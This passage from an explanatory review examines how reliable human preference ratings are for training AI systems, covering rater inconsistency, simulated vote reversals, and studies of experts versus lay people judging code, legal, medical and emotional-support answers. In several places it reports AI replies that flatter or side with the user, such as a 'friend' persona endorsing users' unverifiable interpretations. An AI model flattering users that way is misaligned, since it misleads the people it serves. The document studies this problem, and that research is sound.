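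Wu also found that participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF votes only 56.1% of the time. If every pair divided raters in the same proportion, about 67% would prefer one response and 33% the other. Some of the disagreement may come from people changing their minds and some from stable differences between people. To tell these apart, researchers would have to ask the same raters about the same pairs twice.

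In a separate simulation, Wu reversed a random share of HH-RLHF votes and trained reward models on them. Reversing about 16% of the votes halved the average gap between a small model's scores for chosen and rejected answers, while halving the gap in a larger model took about 33%. Yet reversing 10% lowered the small model's accuracy at predicting votes by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy might not notice the problem. Reversing the closest choices did far more damage than reversing the clearest ones.

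When Wu reversed half the votes in the simulation, the votes no longer contained any information about quality. But the scores of a reward model trained on them correlated more strongly with answer length (0.39) than those of a model trained on the original votes (0.16). A reward model may therefore favor long answers even when raters have not consistently chosen them. The experiment does not show how many real votes are unreliable, because Wu set the rates of reversal.

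Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that researchers should establish whether votes express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, for example, Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart, which suggested that they had no settled opinion. Other research found that the wording or order of options can create a preference on the spot.

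Their paper is mainly an argument, but it includes an analysis of two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If inconsistency were only random noise, removing these raters should not shift average ratings in a particular direction. But people who answer inconsistently may hold different views, so removing them could discard real opinions along with careless answers.

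Judgments of harm are also more open to dispute than many votes about helpfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They add that a rater can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing, such as by always taking "helpful" to mean "informative." Likewise, a rater who always chose the answer that agreed with the user would pass any test of consistency.

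Raters without settled preferences could either hide a bias or produce one, and HH-RLHF's 59% preference for the more agreeable answer fits both possibilities. Perhaps 40% of votes are random, and raters with real preferences choose the agreeable answer 65% of the time. Or perhaps the 60% of votes that express real preferences are evenly divided, while undecided raters choose the agreeable answer 72% of the time. Both give about 59%, and a reward model would learn the same bias from either. Letting raters say that they have no preference could remove most of the bias in the second case, but in the first it would leave a stronger bias in the remaining votes.

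Working conditions might also shift raters' preferences temporarily. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters under prolonged stress may reward different answers than they would when rested, perhaps favoring intense emotional validation. They present a plan for testing this hypothesis but no new data on raters. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less from people who compare ordinary answers.

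The math in the argument is sound. Suppose raters cast 30% of their votes under strain, and choose the more validating answer in 70% of those votes and 50% of the rest. The pooled rate is 56%, which implies a reward gap of 0.24. As with any shared bias, collecting more votes of the same kind would not remove the bias. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal it either, since tired raters might agree because they are all tired.

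If this happens, the bias would come from the job rather than the person, and shorter shifts or a change of tasks might reduce it. A company could test this by having the same raters judge comparable pairs at the start and end of a shift. It could also repeat some pairs on another day to measure how often raters change their minds anyway.

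## Experts and lay people judging the same AI answers

A company that doubts its raters' judgment might hire experts instead. Whether this helps depends on whether they know the answer, know how to check it, or are trained to rate, although one person can have all three skills. For example, a chemist knows that boiling leaves lead in water. A plumber who doesn't know this might still find out with a test kit. A professional rater may know nothing about lead but may have learned to score accuracy separately from tone. Earlier experiments mostly tested knowledge of the subject. Such knowledge weakens the effect of repeating a false statement but does not stop scientists from favoring studies they agree with.

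### Programmers who could run the code

In an early comparison, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) gave the free version of ChatGPT 517 programming questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete. The researchers found errors in 52% of its answers and unnecessary text in 77%.

The researchers then gave 12 programmers, 11 of them students, 20 minutes each to rate pairs of answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a person on Stack Overflow. The programmers could search the web and run code, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or enter it into ChatGPT. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. They failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time.

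ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions in this part of the study wrongly, so about 63% of the preferred ChatGPT answers would have been wrong if accuracy had made no difference. With roughly 20 such choices, the actual figure of 77% amounts to only about three more wrong answers. The programmers also rated the human answers as more correct overall (4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.21). A reward model fitted to their votes would have scored the human answers about 0.63 points higher, so the votes favored the better answers on average despite the missed errors.

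In interviews, seven of the 12 said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe wrong answers. One who liked its style said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something." Six blamed their own lack of expertise. But programmers who had said they knew a topic well were not reliably better at spotting errors in it. With 56 rated pairs, the study could have detected only a large benefit from knowing the topic.

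All 12 programmers tested code from at least one answer. They often missed errors that took more work to find, such as by running a program or reading long documentation. Running the code would not reveal every error, because code that works can still solve the wrong problem, and ChatGPT had misunderstood the question in 54% of the wrong answers.

The 52% error rate is a poor guide to newer models, and none of the later studies described below repeated the experiment with a newer model. If people miss 39% of errors, a model that is wrong 52% of the time will give an unnoticed wrong answer about 20% of the time. A model that is wrong 5% of the time will do so about 2% of the time. But the remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people who rarely find errors have less reason to look for them.

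### Specialists reading in their own field

Polished writing seems to appeal even to people who know the subject. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, asked 20 researchers in natural language processing to compare passages from papers in their field with versions that GPT-3.5 had improved. Two researchers judged each of 200 pairs. They tended to find the improved versions clearer (d = 0.38) and more exciting (d = 0.26). The difference in trustworthiness was smaller (d = 0.10) and just missed statistical significance.

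Some of this preference may be deserved, since several of the instructions to GPT-3.5 asked for clearer or more readable text. The improved passages also tended to contain longer and more difficult words. Oppenheimer's students had judged authors less intelligent for using such words, but specialists may be used to them. The five researchers whom Miletić and Falk interviewed afterwards were generally negative about AI writing, although the group's ratings favored it, so asking experts whether they like AI prose may be a poor way to predict their votes. The study had no lay raters, so it cannot show whether specialists are less drawn to polish than other people.

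In law, separate studies have tested lay people and professionals. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that lay people who did not know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from lawyers. Lawyers often hedge and present both sides, which may have made their advice less appealing. The researchers did not match the two kinds of advice for language complexity, so they could not isolate the effect of hedging.

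In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys compare AI-written documents for 30 tasks, such as drafting questions for a first interview with a client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three versions of each document, with instructions meant to make one better than another. In 1,530 comparisons, the attorneys chose the version meant to be better 66.9% of the time.

Attorneys also scored the documents against lists of criteria that legal experts had written for each task. By those scores, the version meant to be better won only 54.2% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that direct comparison recovers the intended order of quality better than scoring by criteria. Surface features, such as length or polish, may instead have influenced the comparisons more than they influenced the scores. Testing this would require documents that were longer or more polished but meant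 to be worse.

### Just outside one's specialty

People with advanced degrees often rate answers on subjects close to their own. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested how much this gap in expertise matters when people judge long AI-written research reports. They hired five people, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. In the "near-expert" condition, four of the five judged reports on existing questions that they considered within or near their expertise. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five wrote their own questions on topics they knew in depth and judged the resulting reports.

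In one task, people marked passages that did not address the question, and an AI judge did the same. The researchers then chose the ten questions from each condition with the most disagreement between human and AI scores, which gave them 151 disputed passages. They showed these passages to each person, with the AI judge's reasons where available. Each person could keep their own verdict, switch to the AI's, or call the difference subjective.

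People kept their own verdicts only 15 to 17% of the time, whether they were judging as near-experts or as deep experts. They switched to the AI's verdict more often as near-experts and called the difference subjective more often as deep experts (p = 0.004). Deep knowledge seems to have made them less willing to defer to the AI.

The p-value probably overstates the certainty of this result. The 151 passages came from only 20 questions and five people, and one person's decisions are likely to resemble one another. The deep experts had also written the questions, so apart from their knowledge of the field, they had the advantage of knowing what they wanted to find out. Nobody established which verdicts were correct, so some of the switching may have corrected mistakes.

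The experiment measured people's agreement with an AI judge, and they changed their verdicts after seeing that it disagreed with them. This is different from sycophancy, in which an AI's answers match what the user wants to hear. The result is more relevant to companies that show raters an AI's assessment before asking for theirs. At those companies, a rater working slightly outside her field might add less independent judgment than her degree suggests.

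### What trained annotators see in emotional support

Checking whether a reply agrees too readily with a user is harder than looking up a fact about code. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-5.6's replies to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. The model answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist.

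The researchers looked for three kinds of behavior. Suppose a user writes that her sister forgot her birthday out of spite. Replying "That must have hurt" soothes her. Asking whether the sister might have been overwhelmed reframes the event. Replying "She did it to hurt you" endorses the user's interpretation, which neither she nor the model can confirm.

Two clinically trained annotators from a university counseling program coded 60 replies. Ninety-four American adults recruited online each read one post and its three replies, then coded the replies with a simplified version of the same scheme. The table compares the majority lay judgment with the trained annotators' judgment, for cases where both trained annotators agreed.

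| Behavior | Lay majority noticed it when present | Lay majority reported none when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 86% | 59% |
| Reframing | 67% | 80% |
| Endorsing | 60% | 86% |

Lay people missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained annotators identified, even though the researchers had asked them to look for it, as raters in an ordinary preference vote would not be asked to do. The lay raters also found the three versions about equally helpful, scoring the default 2.73 out of 4, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78. But in the full set of about 9,000 replies, the friend version agreed with the user's interpretation of events more often than the therapist version did, by 13 percentage points.

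With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The two trained annotators agreed only moderately about endorsement (0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so their verdicts are an uncertain standard. Individual lay raters hardly agreed at all (0.08), but the average of their ratings for each reply matched the trained annotators' average about as well (0.41) as the two annotators matched each other. Averaging the ratings of several untrained raters may therefore recover part of what one trained rater sees, but it cannot recover what most of them miss.

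The study's results show that replies with similar helpfulness ratings can differ in how much they agree with a user. They also suggest that giving people a coding scheme is not enough to train them. The trained annotators also had clinical knowledge, so the study cannot separate the benefit of that knowledge from that of practice in rating. It reports no helpfulness ratings from these annotators, so it does not show that clinicians would vote differently. Lay people may also have noticed some endorsement and liked it, or reasonably thought it was deserved.

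### The same physicians, two ways of rating

*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the effect of raters' knowledge from that of the rating method, because the same experts rated medical answers in two ways. Six physicians judged answers to 100 real patient questions, with one answer to each question from physicians, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Sometimes the raters scored a whole answer for correctness, and sometimes they scored up to six of its sentences one by one, with the rest of the answer visible. The table shows average correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and length in tokens (words or parts of words).

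| Source of the answer | Average length | Rated as a whole | Rated by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The raters rated physicians' answers the least accurate when they scored whole answers, but judged almost everything the physicians had written correct when they scored individual sentences. Scoring by sentence also raised agreement between raters on correctness from 0.74 to about 0.9. The raters were equally confident in both kinds of rating, so they may not have realized how much the method affected their scores.

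Bologna and colleagues suggest that the raters mistook longer, more elaborate answers for more accurate ones. But length alone doesn't explain the scores well. GPT-4's answers were only 18 tokens longer than the physicians' and scored 0.14 higher, while Llama's were another 46 tokens longer and scored about the same as GPT-4's. The models' style of presentation may have mattered more. The raters may also have marked down brief answers for important omissions, which sentence-by-sentence scoring cannot capture.

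Rating individual sentences instead of whole answers does not improve agreement on every quality. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, because relevance often depends on how sentences fit together. A company could ask raters to check facts sentence by sentence and judge relevance for the whole answer.

### Time, tools and credentials

The physicians took 460 seconds per answer to rate sentence by sentence and 239 to rate whole answers, so the extra time might explain the difference. However, scores based on three of the six sentences correlated strongly with the full scores (above 0.8). Rating three sentences should take about as long as rating a whole answer, although the researchers estimated this from ratings they had already collected. If the estimate holds, focusing raters on individual claims matters more than giving them more time.

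The physicians' whole-answer ratings differed so much from their sentence ratings despite their credentials. Their specialties included surgery, radiology and pathology, while the questions concerned primary care, so a medical degree did not guarantee that they knew each answer. Hosking's team marked far more errors than their hurried workers did, although the team were not specialists in the subjects they checked. Careful checking may therefore help a rater judge factual claims more than relevant credentials do.

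Tools help only raters who know what to check. A programmer who did not understand the question could have run the code for an hour and learned only that it worked. Time also matters. The programmers could run any code they liked but still missed many errors, partly because they had about four minutes for each pair of answers. Knowledge and checking can support each other, and none of these studies varied them separately. An experiment could do so by giving specialists and lay people the same answers, with and without time and reliable sources for checking them, while changing only the answers' length or tone.

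With a trustworthy source and a minute or two, a lay rater could probably judge the answer about lead as well as the chemist. She can't look up whether the user's sister forgot the birthday out of spite, so to judge that reply she would have to notice that it had treated a guess as a fact. Training in rating may help her do that more than a search engine or a degree in chemistry would.
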